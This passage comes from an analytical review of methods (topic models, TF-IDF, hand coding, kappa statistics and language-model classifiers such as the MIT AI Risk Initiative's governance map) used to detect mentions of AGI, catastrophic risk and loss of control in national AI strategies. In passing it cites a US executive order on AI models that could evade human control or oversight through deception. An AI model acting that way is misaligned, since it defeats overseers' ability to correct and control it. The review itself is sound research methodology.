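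Singh and colleagues also started from the OECD database, but many of the links were dead, so they had to look for those documents elsewhere. The Stimson Center, the Washington think tank that co-published the report, gives the total as 213 documents, while the body of the report gives 221: 54 national plans and 167 documents from ministries, commissions and other bodies. In the national plans, the top words in the topic for the US, China and Japan include "benchmark", "hardware" and "cybersecurity". Those for Thailand, South Korea, Ukraine and Mauritius include "agriculture", "food" and "robot", and those for Greece and Cyprus include "tourism".

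Some of these topics may partly reflect how officials write. The German-Swiss, Commonwealth and EU topics each have "centre" or "programme", in British spelling, among their top words. The top words for Latin America and Spain include "axis", which the researchers trace to a machine translation of the Spanish *ejes*. When they added the other 167 documents, "harm" appeared in topics with "bias" and "discrimination", and "attack" appeared in one with "trustworthy" and "chip". The words grouped with "harm" suggest unfair treatment of individuals. The researchers read the "attack" topic as concern about outside threats to AI systems, which differs from concern about losing control of those systems.

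### Topics made of cookie notices

The Gothenburg corpus was larger and much messier. Söderwall and Telešova collected text from 761 working links, machine-translated what was not in English, and got 3.1 million tokens (words or parts of words). They used the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index to sort countries into full democracies, flawed democracies, hybrid regimes and authoritarian regimes, and modelled each group separately.

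Söderwall and Telešova also compared LDA with BERTopic, a newer method that takes account of meaning. BERTopic first splits the texts into chunks, here of 512 tokens. A language model turns each chunk into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that chunks with similar meanings have similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then groups chunks that lie close together, and the program describes each group by the words unusually common in it. An important setting is the minimum cluster size, the smallest number of chunks that can form a group. The researchers used values between two and ten.

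The two methods produced 89 topics, none of them on AGI, catastrophic risk or loss of control. For full democracies, BERTopic found topics on facial recognition and deepfakes, but also on the cookie notices of British government websites and a disclaimer telling visitors not to enter their credit card details. Another topic included the parcel locker at a Brussels university. Söderwall and Telešova estimate that about a third of the BERTopic topics for this group came from such irrelevant text. Several topics for flawed democracies concerned American military law, because the US material was several times longer than any other country's in that group.

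Cookie notices form a topic because websites repeat them in almost the same words, which makes them easy to cluster, not because governments consider them more important than AGI. This suggests that BERTopic can detect small subjects. The full-democracy texts would make roughly 2,500 overlapping chunks, and five similar chunks, or 0.2 per cent of the total, were enough for a cluster. A few strategies with a full page each on AGI might therefore have produced a topic. A single sentence on AGI would not, because it fills less than a tenth of its chunk and the embedding mostly reflects the rest. If the sentence appears in a section on research funding, BERTopic will group the chunk with others on that subject.

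LDA scored higher on coherence for three of the four groups, but Söderwall and Telešova found BERTopic's topics easier to interpret. However, a model can produce coherent, interpretable topics and still leave out every subject that governments mention only briefly.

### A word list in place of topics

The Arab Monetary Fund study starts from a list of terms under four headings based on the International Monetary Fund's index of AI preparedness: digital infrastructure, human capital, innovation, and regulation and ethics. Bendob calls this method "taxonomy-guided topic modelling", but it doesn't estimate any topics from the documents, and the study lists topic modelling as future research. Three of the eleven documents in the corpus (those of Algeria, Lebanon and Morocco) are general digital strategies.

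Each term gets a TF-IDF score, which is high if a term is frequent in one document and rare in the others:

TF-IDF = (hits for the term ÷ total words in the document) × log(number of documents ÷ number of documents with the term)

Tf-idf weighting greatly increases the relative weight of rare words. Suppose a study covers 11 strategies of 20,000 words each. "Digital" appears 200 times in one strategy and also occurs in nine others, while "AGI" appears once in that strategy and nowhere else. The ratio of their raw counts in that strategy is 200 to 1. With natural logarithms, their tf-idf scores there are about 0.00095 and 0.00012, a ratio of 8 to 1.

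The study's list contains no term for AGI, catastrophic risk or loss of control, so the study could not have scored any of them. Adding a fifth heading for these subjects would have taken a few minutes. If a strategy called for human oversight of superintelligent machines, the word "oversight" could raise its score for regulation and ethics, and readers of the results would not know why. Bendob found that digital infrastructure got the most emphasis, and that countries with lower preparedness scores tended to give the listed subjects more weight. Neither finding concerns catastrophic risk.

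### The arithmetic of a rare subject

Suppose each of the 54 countries in a corpus has a strategy of 20,000 words, with one passage of 30 words on AGI. Together these passages make up 1,620 of the corpus's 1.08 million words, or 0.15 per cent, the same share as in each strategy. In a model with 15 topics, the average topic accounts for 72,000 words, or 6.7 per cent of the corpus, which is about 44 times as much. The model would need about 667 topics for the average topic to be as small as the AGI passages.

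A topic can be small, but the number of topics is fixed, so a topic for AGI would force two other subjects, say health and agriculture, to share one. Suppose ten of the 54 strategies have the passage, for a total of 300 words, and a separate topic would make each of those words a hundred times more probable. Fitting the model roughly means increasing the logarithm of the probability of the corpus, which the AGI topic would raise by 300 × ln 100, or about 1,380. If health and agriculture are topics of average size, they have 144,000 words between them. Merging them would lower the logarithm by about 1,450 if it made each of those words just 1 per cent less probable, and the real loss would probably be much larger. The best model of the corpus therefore has no topic for AGI.

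LDA still has to assign the words of the passage on catastrophic risk to some topic, probably research or regulation, whose shares rise very slightly. The passage won't show up in the lists of top words, because a word that occurs ten times in a million has little chance of being among the ten most probable words in a large topic.

Preparing the text can also remove a subject's name before the model runs. Researchers usually delete words that appear throughout a corpus. This makes sense for most purposes, but in a corpus on AI these words include "artificial" and "intelligence". Söderwall and Telešova deleted both before fitting LDA, a step that reduces "artificial general intelligence" to "general". The team that studied 31 strategies deleted "AI" and standard abbreviations, which may have included "AGI".

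For all these reasons, a document can mention a subject even when a topic model finds no topic for it. In the foreword to the George Mason report, for example, David Bray of the Stimson Center describes the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI to pursue the outcomes people want, as unsolved for several kinds of neural network. A topic model fitted to a collection of similar reports would produce topics on countries, data and skills, and almost certainly none on alignment.

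If twenty of the 54 national plans had each contained a 2,000-word chapter on AGI, the subject would have made up nearly 4 per cent of the corpus, and a model with 15 topics might well have produced a topic for it. Since no such topic appeared, it's unlikely that many governments were devoting whole chapters to AGI by 2023. These models can't show whether governments were writing sentences or paragraphs about it.

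### Ways to find a rare subject

Increasing the number of topics is a poor remedy, because a researcher would have to read through hundreds of them, many about cookie notices or single countries, and the passages on AGI might still be scattered among them. Splitting the documents into paragraphs helps more. A 30-word passage is 0.15 per cent of a long strategy but 30 per cent of a 100-word paragraph, so an embedding of the paragraph would reflect it. With BERTopic, the researcher would also need to set a very small minimum cluster size and read the paragraphs left outside every cluster, because a subject that only one government mentions will be among them.

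Researchers can also seed a topic by choosing some words, such as "superintelligence", "AGI" and "human-level", and giving them extra weight in one topic at the start. The model then adds other words that occur near them to that topic. This method can detect a rare subject only if the seeds are words that governments actually use, and if phrases such as "artificial general intelligence" are joined into single terms before the common words are deleted. The researcher must also check that the topic has not drifted, because "general" and "research" can dominate it if they are much more frequent than the seeds. A seeded topic exists whether or not anyone wrote about the subject, and LDA usually gives every document at least a tiny share of every topic. A share above zero is therefore not evidence of a mention, and the researcher has to read the passages to confirm one.

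A researcher can prevent drift by fixing the topics completely. *Good AI for Good* (2022) did this by defining each topic in advance as a finite set of words, in order to look for the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals in the Nordic countries' AI strategies. A set of words about loss of control would detect even a single use of any of them. But this method is close to a keyword count and misses the same passages.

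The most promising remedy is probably reverse topic search, which the 25-country study used in 2020 alongside an ordinary topic model. In a reverse search, the researcher starts with a subject and looks for the texts closest to it, whereas an ordinary model takes documents and returns subjects. With embeddings, the query can be a full description, such as "people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system", and the search can find passages that share none of its words. For a rare subject, the search has to compare the query with individual paragraphs rather than whole strategies, in which the passage would again be 0.15 per cent of the text. A person also has to read the results, because the search will always find a closest paragraph, even in a strategy that never mentions the subject.

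Researchers could also measure how well any of these methods works. They could write passages on AGI and loss of control in different styles, insert them into real strategies, and count how many the method recovers. The share recovered would be an estimate of *r*, the probability of catching a relevant passage. The UK's sentence from 2021 would be a good first test. Ordinary LDA with 15 topics would probably recover none of the inserted passages. The five studies aimed to identify governments' main priorities, so they had little need for such a test, and none appears to include one.

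If a reverse search returned the ten closest 100-word paragraphs from each of 100 strategies, a person would have 100,000 words to read. That would take about a day, compared with more than a week for the 2 million words of the full texts.

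## Strategies coded and interpreted by human readers

A human reader can recognise a warning about uncontrollable AI in almost any wording, which keyword counts and ordinary topic models can't do reliably. But researchers who compare dozens of strategies can't report everything they read, so they sort passages into categories and publish the totals. A warning without its own category is counted under a broader one. The largest comparison of this kind, by Faveri and Bhasin, has no category for AGI, existential risk or loss of control.

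### How hand coding works

Researchers start with a codebook, a fixed list of categories (codes) with rules for applying them. They can take the codes from theory or from their own questions, or they can add a code whenever they notice a recurring subject in the documents, which is called inductive coding. Many combine the two approaches. For example, *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) took its first codes from theory and added more after a first round of reading, for a total of thirty.

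The researchers then label passages. For example, *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), a study of how adults with different skills might judge Canada's strategy *AI for All*, labelled passages about government actions as policies, and passages about risks, barriers and constraints as challenges. Merging similar passages left 20 policies and nine challenges, including unequal access, public trust and AI literacy, and privacy and online harms. If the strategy had contained a sentence on losing control of AI, it would have counted as a challenge, because that label covers any risk. But the researchers might then have merged it with public trust, and it would not have appeared in the list of nine.

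To compare many strategies, researchers usually reduce the labels to a table with a row for each strategy and a column for each code. They enter 1 if the code applies anywhere in the strategy and 0 if it doesn't, so each column's sum is the number of strategies with that code. A single sentence counts the same as a whole chapter, which suits a rarely mentioned subject like catastrophic risk as long as it has its own column.

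### Agreement between coders

Two people can label the same passage differently, so careful researchers have two coders work separately on the same documents and then compare the results. The simplest measure is the share of decisions on which the coders agree, but it can be misleading when the subject is rare. Suppose two coders look for mentions of loss of control in 74 strategies. Each finds them in three strategies, but only one strategy is the same. The coders agree on that one and on the 69 that neither marked, so they agree on 70 out of 74, or 95 per cent. But they agree on only one of the five strategies that either of them marked.

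Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Two coders who each marked three of the 74 strategies at random would agree on about 92.2 per cent of them. With observed agreement of 94.6 per cent, kappa is (0.946 − 0.922) ÷ (1 − 0.922), or about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Gwet's AC1, which AGORA used, estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.94 for the same two coders. Coders can therefore get a high AC1 on a rare code even if they seldom mark the same documents. Kappa, in contrast, can be misleadingly low when coders disagree about only a handful of cases. For a subject like loss of control, it's best to publish how many documents each coder marked and how many they both marked.

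Faveri and Bhasin report no measure of agreement between coders for their 74 strategies. This omission matters more for a code they found in 15 strategies than for one they found in nearly all of them, where a few disputed cases would not change the conclusion.

### What governments write about most

Faveri and Bhasin read every strategy twice, once to build the codebook and once to apply it. They divided the codes into goals (what a strategy is meant to achieve), approaches (how the government will achieve it) and principles (the values the government will respect). They looked for underlying ideas rather than exact words. Whenever they applied a code, they copied the supporting text into a spreadsheet. For example, a line in Spain's 2024 strategy about new graduate and master's courses in AI supports a code for increasing the number of highly skilled AI workers. They then converted the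 codes into ones and zeros.

| Code | Type | Strategies, out of 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Support national AI research | Approach | 71 |
| Ethical AI use | Principle | 68 |
| Build capacity | Goal | 61 |
| Become an AI leader | Goal | 59 |
| Build capacity through research and development | Goal | 56 |
| Build capacity through skills | Goal | 49 |
| Human rights and freedoms | Goal | 23 |
| National security and law and order | Goal | 15 |

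Fewer than 30 strategies encourage public consultations, and fewer than 35 include respect for human dignity as a principle. Faveri and Bhasin conclude that governments have converged on research, competitiveness and the language of ethics, but not on commitments to put the ethics into practice. They warn that this could amount to ethics washing, in which governments use ethical language without acting on it.

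The count of 23 strategies for human rights includes only those that make human rights a goal. The codebook has a separate principle for upholding human rights, so a strategy that pursued economic growth while promising to respect human rights could count under the principle but not the goal. More than 23 strategies may therefore mention human rights. A count of strategies that mention catastrophic risk could also miss some if it covered only goals, since a government is more likely to promise to guard against a catastrophe than to make that the purpose of its AI strategy.

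The study also provides little evidence about change over time. Its charts show the number of strategies with each code in each year, but 18 of the strategies date from 2019 and only five from 2025. A code that appeared in every 2025 strategy would still have a lower total than one that appeared in a third of the 2019 strategies. Faveri and Bhasin acknowledge this problem, but they decided against percentages because one or two documents could change the result drastically in years with few strategies.

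### African, European and Nordic-Baltic strategies

Faveri and Bhasin also compared national strategies with three regional ones, from the African Union, the European Commission and the Nordic-Baltic countries. Of the three groups, the African national strategies were closest to their regional strategy. They share its emphasis on growth, benefits to society, ethical use and data protection. Kenya's 2025 strategy, for example, aims to make the country Africa's leading AI hub. Only two of the national strategies' goals are missing from the regional one. The few differences include plans to attract AI talent from abroad.

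They suggest that African governments with limited capacity for AI policy used the African Union's strategy as a template. If so, researchers should be careful about treating each government's omissions as a separate decision. For example, ten strategies could all omit loss of control because their governments took the list of subjects from one template that omits it.

In the EU, national strategies match the Commission's on regulation, skills and economic goals. Most member states don't share the Commission's emphasis on diversity and inclusion, but member states mention human rights and national security as goals more often than the Commission does. The Commission's text dates from 2025, years after many member states published theirs, so its influence can't explain all the similarities. A more likely source is the Commission's 2018 coordinated plan, which asked member states to have national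 strategies by mid-2019.

In the Nordic-Baltic comparison, the national and regional texts share five goals and ten approaches, and all stress ethics and transparency, but many national goals don't appear in the regional strategy. Faveri and Bhasin interpret that strategy as a declaration of shared values rather than a working plan. None of the regional findings concerns catastrophic risk, so they can't show whether African governments worry about it more or less than European ones.

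### How the codebook would file a sentence on uncontrollable AI

The codebook has 84 codes, 22 broad and 62 specific. Three of the specific codes concern safety: "Ensure Safety and Security", "Safe and Responsible AI" and "Addresses Safety and Ethical Risks". A fourth, "Anticipate and Address Societal Changes", could also cover a very large risk. The table lists four invented sentences on loss of control and the code that coders would probably give each one. For each, it also gives an invented sentence on an ordinary subject that would get the same code.

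| Sentence on loss of control | Likely code | Ordinary sentence with the same code |
|---|---|---|
| "A new institute will test whether people can still shut down advanced AI systems." | Approach: Ensure Safety and Security | "Hospitals will protect their AI systems from hackers." |
| "The ministry will study how the country should prepare for AI that people cannot control." | Approach: Anticipate and Address Societal Changes | "The ministry will study how AI affects family life." |
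| "Developers must keep advanced AI under human control." | Principle: Safe and Responsible AI | "Developers must test classroom chatbots before schools use them." |
| "New rules will address the risk that AI escapes human control." | Principle: Addresses Safety and Ethical Risks | "New rules will stop recruitment software from discriminating against women." |

Adding up the codes hides differences between sentences that received the same code. Suppose a government's 2019 strategy promises to protect hospitals from hackers, and its 2025 strategy adds a chapter on shutting down advanced AI. Both strategies get a 1 for "Ensure Safety and Security", so the table shows no change.

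A warning might not get any code if it doesn't come with a promise to act. For example, "Some scientists fear that people could lose control of advanced AI" is not a goal, an approach or a principle. One coder could stretch the code on societal changes to include it, but another might reasonably leave it out.

Some of the lost information may still be in the spreadsheet, because Faveri and Bhasin saved the text behind each code. If a coder labelled a passage on loss of control as safety and copied it, anyone with the file could find it in a few minutes. But a code of 1 requires only one passage, so a coder who had already copied a line about hospitals may not have copied a later passage about shutting down advanced AI. A strategy may therefore mention loss of control even if the spreadsheet contains no passage about it.

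### Whether codes drawn from the texts are a fair guide

The codebook has no code for loss of control, but its codes came from the strategies, so two people reading all 74 texts would probably have added one if governments had written much about the subject. Faveri and Bhasin have codes even for using the media and for collective debate, which they report that strategies rarely mention. Since such minor subjects got codes, it's unlikely that loss of control was a major theme in many strategies.

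But the defence doesn't show that governments were silent. The corpus almost certainly includes the UK's 2021 strategy, which has a sentence on AGI, yet the codebook has no code for the subject. Researchers who build codes from texts have to decide how finely to divide each topic. A researcher interested in universities might separate research centres, research collaboration and knowledge transfer, as this codebook does, and put every kind of danger under safety. A specialist in catastrophic risk could code the same strategies with several categories of danger and only one for research.

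Faveri and Bhasin suggest adding a code for AI safety frameworks because newer strategies give them more weight. This would be an improvement, but the same code would still cover plans for testing medical devices and plans for keeping control of advanced AI. To measure catastrophic risk, coders would need separate codes for existential risk, loss of control and CBRN uplift, and two for AGI to distinguish governments that want to build it from those that fear it.

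Radu (2026, *Charting the AI Landscape*) analysed strategies from 25 countries under eight headings: public-sector adoption, ethics, regulation, environmental sustainability, international cooperation, funding, business and the workforce. Radu found that a few strategies have sections on "green AI", while the large majority don't take ecological effects into account. Because Radu checked every strategy for this subject, the finding is good evidence that most of these governments neglected it in their strategies. The study can't support a similar conclusion about catastrophic risk because it had no heading for it.

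### Stories of hope, fear and competition

Other researchers study the stories governments tell about AI: what the problem is, who should solve it, and what will happen if nobody does. *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* (2026) uses case studies to argue that the stories policymakers believe about AI determine what regulation covers.

*Strategically Constructed Narratives on Artificial Intelligence* (Guenduez and Mettler, 2023) is the widest of these studies, covering the AI policies of 33 countries. Guenduez and Mettler fitted a structural topic model, which lets the share of each topic vary with details such as a document's country and date, and then interpreted the results as narratives. They identified six common narratives, whose prominence varied between countries and over time, and three roles that governments want to play: enabler, leader and regulator. They argue that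 governments use rhetoric to downplay the risks of AI or extol its opportunities.

Mettler and Gündüz's abstract doesn't mention existential risk, and their study's design makes such a finding unlikely. They used a topic model to decide which themes to interpret, so a subject too rare to form a topic would probably never have been interpreted. They also finished the study before ChatGPT came out. Their project page, *Analysing AI-policy narratives*, lists algorithmic inequality, reinforced totalitarianism, markets dominated by a few firms, job losses and political unrest as the challenges that AI poses to governments. Some of these could be catastrophic, but the list doesn't include loss of control.

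In *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026) hand-coded the emotional language in 22 European strategies published between September 2017 and February 2020, totalling 1,068 pages. They found that governments pair fear with hope to create a sense of urgency. Finland warns of mass unemployment, Belgium of recruitment software that favours men, and the Netherlands of privacy violations. Many governments also fear falling behind in a global race.

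The study's introduction says that policy documents also appeal to superintelligence and the technological singularity, a hypothetical point when AI progress becomes too fast for people to follow. But it supports this claim by citing books on those subjects, and none of the fears the study quotes from the 22 strategies concerns either one. This suggests that superintelligence was at most a minor theme in the strategies, though the researchers were looking for emotional patterns rather than listing every risk. They checked their interpretations with officials who had helped write strategies, but did not calculate an agreement score.

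Officials may also leave human extinction out of a strategy because they want to calm the public, even if they worry about it themselves. Bucher and colleagues interviewed three policy experts, one of whom described "hysteria" about AI in the media as a problem that strategy writers had to deal with. One interview can't show how common this motive is, but it means that a careful reading of a strategy may reveal what a government wanted to say in public, and not everything its officials considered important.

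Bucher and colleagues also tested their reading with VADER, a program that scores sentences as positive or negative from a list of words. Austria's and Iceland's strategies had unusually large shares of negative sentences. VADER measures tone rather than subject, so a sentence about unemployment and one about extinction could receive the same score.

More recent studies of the great powers focus on competition. In *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)*, Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach (2026) reconstructed the narratives of the US, China and the EU from government documents and strategy papers. They expect the race between the US and China to intensify, and they describe the EU as more of a bystander that hopes to lead on international norms and standards. In *How national narratives drive AI policy*, Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues (2026)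 reviewed the narratives of the same three powers and concluded that the differences between them make cooperation harder. They suggest that governments start with narrow technical areas where they have the same needs.

Neither study lists existential risk among its main findings. Both aim to identify each power's dominant narrative, so they would probably leave out a short passage on extinction in a strategy about winning a race. A race narrative can also include AGI as the prize rather than a danger.

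### India's seven documents

Sumit, Buragohain and Singh (2026) combined computer methods with close reading in *Artificial Intelligence Governance as Policy Discourse*, a study of India. They collected 260 government documents, kept about 40 after a first check, and chose seven to represent national policy. One is the 2018 national strategy, and the others are reports on responsible AI, jobs, economic growth, informal workers and cybersecurity. They divided the seven documents into 37 sections, grouped the text by subject with BERTopic, and used word lists to score each section for language about risk and opportunity.

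Growth and innovation dominate the strategic sections, while language about risk appears mainly in the sections on regulation, security and data protection. The six themes are governance, data protection, innovation, ethics, security and skills. AGI, existential risk and loss of control are not among them. A passage on uncontrollable AI would most likely fall under security, which is typically marked by the words "security", "misuse", "risk" and "cyber".

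The reported settings also don't fit the results. With a minimum of ten texts per topic, 37 sections could produce at most three topics, but Sumit and colleagues report merging more than six topics into six themes. They may have run the model on smaller pieces of text or with other settings. A ten-text minimum would hide any subject that India's government discussed in only a few places.

The study's seven documents do not include the India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025, an obvious place to look for newer kinds of risk. The study is therefore good evidence that growth dominates the selected documents, but weak evidence about whether the Indian government has considered catastrophic risk.

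### "Catastrophic" in American security texts

Of the studies in this group, only Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for catastrophic and existential risk in government texts and reported on it directly. They studied how people in the United States present AI as a security issue, which a speaker can do by naming an enemy and calling for emergency measures, or by describing possible future harms and calling for precautions. Their 25 texts came from government bodies, from scientists and other experts, and from CNN and *The New York Times*. The government texts included executive orders and official reports, so the sample isn't a set of national strategies.

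One study counted how often its codes occurred together. The code for "catastrophic" appeared 41 times with "control", 19 times with "regulation" and never with "militarization". Catastrophic language was therefore separate from military language, although "control" may include export controls as well as control over AI systems.

The word "catastrophic" recurs in three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists from several countries. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that domestic government documents lacked the same urgency. Most of the government texts concern rivalry with other countries or managing risk. The 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence mentions China 696 times. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, by contrast, "risk" and "regulation" make up more than 60 per cent of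 the labels.

The government documents addressed the dangers, despite the difference in urgency. Biden's order covered AI models that could pose serious risks to security, such as one that could help to evade human control or oversight through deception, which is very close to loss of control. A coder with a code for loss of control would have recorded a mention, but someone looking for the scientists' vocabulary could easily conclude that the government had not mentioned it.

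The study also mentions a clear case of AGI being treated as an ambition. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI faster.

### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) argues that catastrophic AI risk is already influencing policy and drawing attention away from present harms, such as the power of large technology companies and the use of AI to police vulnerable groups. It cites a September 2023 speech to the European Parliament in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI". It also cites SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety testing and made companies liable for catastrophic harm, though the governor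 vetoed it.

These examples show that the idea has reached politicians, but they are only a speech and a failed bill. The study's main evidence is a review of 81 academic papers, each read by at least two of the three researchers. Bareis and colleagues found that many of the papers make bold claims with little support and barely discuss politics or infrastructure. Even if this criticism of the academic literature is right, it isn't evidence that governments have neglected present harms. Oldenburg and Papyshev's *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) raises a similar concern about how competing stories of AI shape regulation, but it examines manifestos rather than government texts.

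The opposite worry is that governments that never discuss severe risks will fail to prepare for them. Among researchers who work from policy texts, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells come closest to this view, although they don't claim that national strategies omit these risks. Both work for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, and they want governments to address global risks from AI through ordinary policy and international cooperation. They worry that a government that treats AI as an emergency may take extraordinary powers or race its rivals to build more dangerous systems.

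A government can reduce a global risk without discussing the survival of humanity. For example, a state that fears a biological attack at home might require AI companies to limit what their models can do in biology, which would also benefit other countries.

This works best when the government knows which danger it wants to prevent. A general promise of safe AI would not require anyone to test whether people can still shut down an advanced system. The lack of any plan for loss of control could therefore be a serious gap in a strategy, though omitting the word "extinction" is not one in itself.

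The coded strategies give little support to the claim that talk of catastrophe has crowded out present harms. Nearly all the strategies that Faveri and Bhasin coded include ethical AI use, and privacy, transparency and trust are among the consistent themes. Most of the dangers that Bucher and colleagues quote concern jobs, bias, privacy and economic decline. Human rights are a much rarer goal than building capacity or becoming an AI leader. If anything crowds out human rights in these documents, it's probably economic ambition. Concern about extinction could still be taking up parliamentary time or research money, which a study of strategies wouldn't detect.

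With separate codes for existential risk and loss of control, researchers could test directly whether these subjects take space from privacy, jobs and human rights. They would compare strategies that mention either subject with other strategies of similar length and date. If both groups have as much on privacy, jobs and human rights, existential risk and loss of control probably don't displace those topics.

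## Classification of policy texts by language models

A language model can apply a codebook to documents much faster than a person can, and it can recognise a subject even when the wording is unfamiliar. The largest project to use one on AI policy, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's governance map, has categories close to catastrophic risk, unlike the topic models and most hand-coded studies. But most of its texts are American laws and bills rather than national AI strategies. When a subject is rarely mentioned, even a fairly accurate model can produce more false positives than true ones.

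### How a model applies a list of risks

Researchers write a prompt that lists and defines the risks, gives the scoring rules and includes the policy text. The model returns a label or a score for each risk. Requiring a supporting quotation as well lets a person check a label without rereading the document.

Some researchers give the model short passages, where it is less likely to miss a relevant sentence than in a long report. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched public documents from 200 large companies for 165 terms and extracted 7,085 passages around the matches. They used a model first to determine whether each passage acknowledged any AI risk, and then to determine which of 24 risks it acknowledged.

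The MIT governance map uses the same 24 risks but scores whole documents. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) set out its scoring rules in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*. The examples in the table are invented.

| Score | Rule | Example for "AI pursuing its own goals" |
|---|---|---|
| 1, no coverage | The document doesn't mention the risk | "The ministry will fund 200 doctoral places in AI." |
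| 2, minimal coverage | A few sentences at most, with no specific measures | "Advanced AI may come to pursue goals that its developers did not intend." |
| 3, good coverage | Measures with clear procedures, usually at least a paragraph | A paragraph that makes developers test for unintended goals before release and send the results to a regulator |

A strategy that warned of human extinction but included no plans to address it would get a score of 2. One of the map's ready-made charts shows only documents with a score of 3, so it would leave that strategy out.

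To check a language model's labels, researchers have people independently label some of the same texts. People also disagree with each other, so the useful comparison is between model-human agreement and human-human agreement.

### The pilot and the update

In the pilot study *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (October 2025), Mylius, Slattery and colleagues compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. According to CSET, which had two researchers on the team, the group chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used it to classify over 950 documents from the AGORA archive.

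CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* announced an update in April 2026 that covers more than 1,000 documents. A newsletter summary by learnbydoingwithsteven reports that the researchers replaced a five-point scale with a three-point one because it was more reliable. They also rewrote the prompts to make the model less overconfident.

In the pilot, the most covered risks were governance failure, security vulnerabilities in AI systems, and lack of transparency. In the current version of the map, the MIT AI Risk Initiative lists the most covered risks as security vulnerabilities, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, loss of privacy, and lack of transparency. The least covered are AI welfare and rights, risks from interactions between several AI systems, the devaluation of human work and culture, the centralisation of power, and environmental harm. The categories closest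 to catastrophic risk are not among the most or least covered.

### The categories nearest to catastrophic risk

Hung and colleagues published exact counts for part of the collection, 684 US federal documents whose last major activity was between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The table shows the categories closest to catastrophic risk, with some others for comparison. A score of 2 or 3 counts as a mention.

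| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of 684 | Good coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | 38 | 5.6% | 10 |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112, or possibly 160 | 16.4% or 23.4% | 48 or 62 |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 64 | 9.4% | 16 |
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | 332 | 48.5% | 73 |
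| Governance failure | 267 | 39.0% | 107 |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1.3% | 1 |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The count for weapons is uncertain because the paper's appendix puts the definition of weapons risk under the heading for fraud, and vice versa. The headings are probably wrong, since Hung and colleagues number fraud 4.2 and weapons 4.3, but Saeri and colleagues, who use the same list, number fraud 4.3. If the counts follow the numbers, 160 documents mention weapons and 112 mention fraud. This would also explain why only 20 per cent of the documents on "fraud" mention finance and insurance.

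None of the categories matches loss of control exactly. The closest is "AI pursuing its own goals", which includes AI systems that seek power or spread copies of themselves. But it also covers any system that conflicts with ethical standards or its users' goals, so a badly designed chatbot might qualify. "Loss of human agency and autonomy" has a similar name, but it concerns people who hand over important decisions to AI or feel disempowered by it. An example is a benefits office that lets software decide every claim, even though staff could still switch the software off.

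The classification has no category for extinction. Its weapons category includes AI assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but also ordinary malware and autonomous weapons. This category overlaps with the one for dangerous capabilities, whose definition mentions weapons development and cyber-offence, so adding the two counts would count some documents twice.

These counts measure how many documents mention a risk, and many of those documents never became law. The MIT AI Risk Initiative classified the overwhelming majority of documents in its map as hard law, meaning legally binding rules. Only 43 per cent of those had been enacted, while 46 per cent were defunct and the rest were still proposals. A senator who reintroduced the same failed bill every two years could therefore raise the count for a risk several times.

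The dashboards can divide the counts by jurisdiction, but this wouldn't give a fair comparison of regions because 684 of the documents are US federal and only a few hundred come from American states, companies and all other countries. The MIT AI Risk Initiative plans to add more documents from elsewhere.

### Governance language and "governance failure"

The MIT team found that the model tends to overstate a document's coverage of risks when the document contains language about governance. The clearest case is "governance failure", the risk that rules and oversight don't keep pace with AI. The model can detect this risk from the phrase "risk management" alone, although nearly every AI law contains similar language. The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledged in a note to an earlier version of the map that the model did not identify this category reliably enough for the category's high ranking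 to be usable.

Under the scoring rules, a description of ordinary governance structures now counts as a mention of governance failure only if the document explains how those structures might fail. This probably helped, but governance failure still ranks second in the current map, with 39 per cent of the federal documents scored as mentioning it. Similarly, 251 federal documents are scored as mentioning "competitive dynamics", the risk that a race to build AI leads to unsafe systems, but many of them may only say that the United States should win the race.

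*Introducing HALC* (2025), which presents a method for writing coding prompts, reports a test in which a language model had to find passages on migration in party manifestos. In the American texts, the model often included general statements about national values, diversity or border security that human coders had left out. A model asked to find mentions of loss of control over AI could make the same mistake with a sentence on human oversight of recruitment software.

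### What six documents can show

Six documents were enough to compare the cost of five models and to find prompts that confused everyone. Scoring each document on 24 risks produced 144 scores per reviewer or model, enough to measure overall agreement. But each reviewer or model gave only six scores for any single risk, and all six documents came from US jurisdictions.

If 5.6 per cent of documents discuss AI pursuing its own goals, the chance that none of six randomly chosen documents does so is 0.944⁶, or about 71 per cent. The pilot would then provide no information about how often the model misses the subject. If one of the six did discuss it, the estimated miss rate would be either zero or 100 per cent. A random sample would need about 360 documents to contain 20 that discuss this risk.

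The pilot also couldn't show that the rate of false hits is low. Even if none of the six documents discussed the risk and the model correctly gave all six a 1, that result would have at least a 5 per cent chance of occurring with any false-hit rate up to 39 per cent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, researchers would need about 300 documents that don't discuss the risk, with no false hits among them.

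The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes its findings as indicative. It uses spot checks to correct the model and is conducting a systematic validation study.

### False hits when a subject is rare

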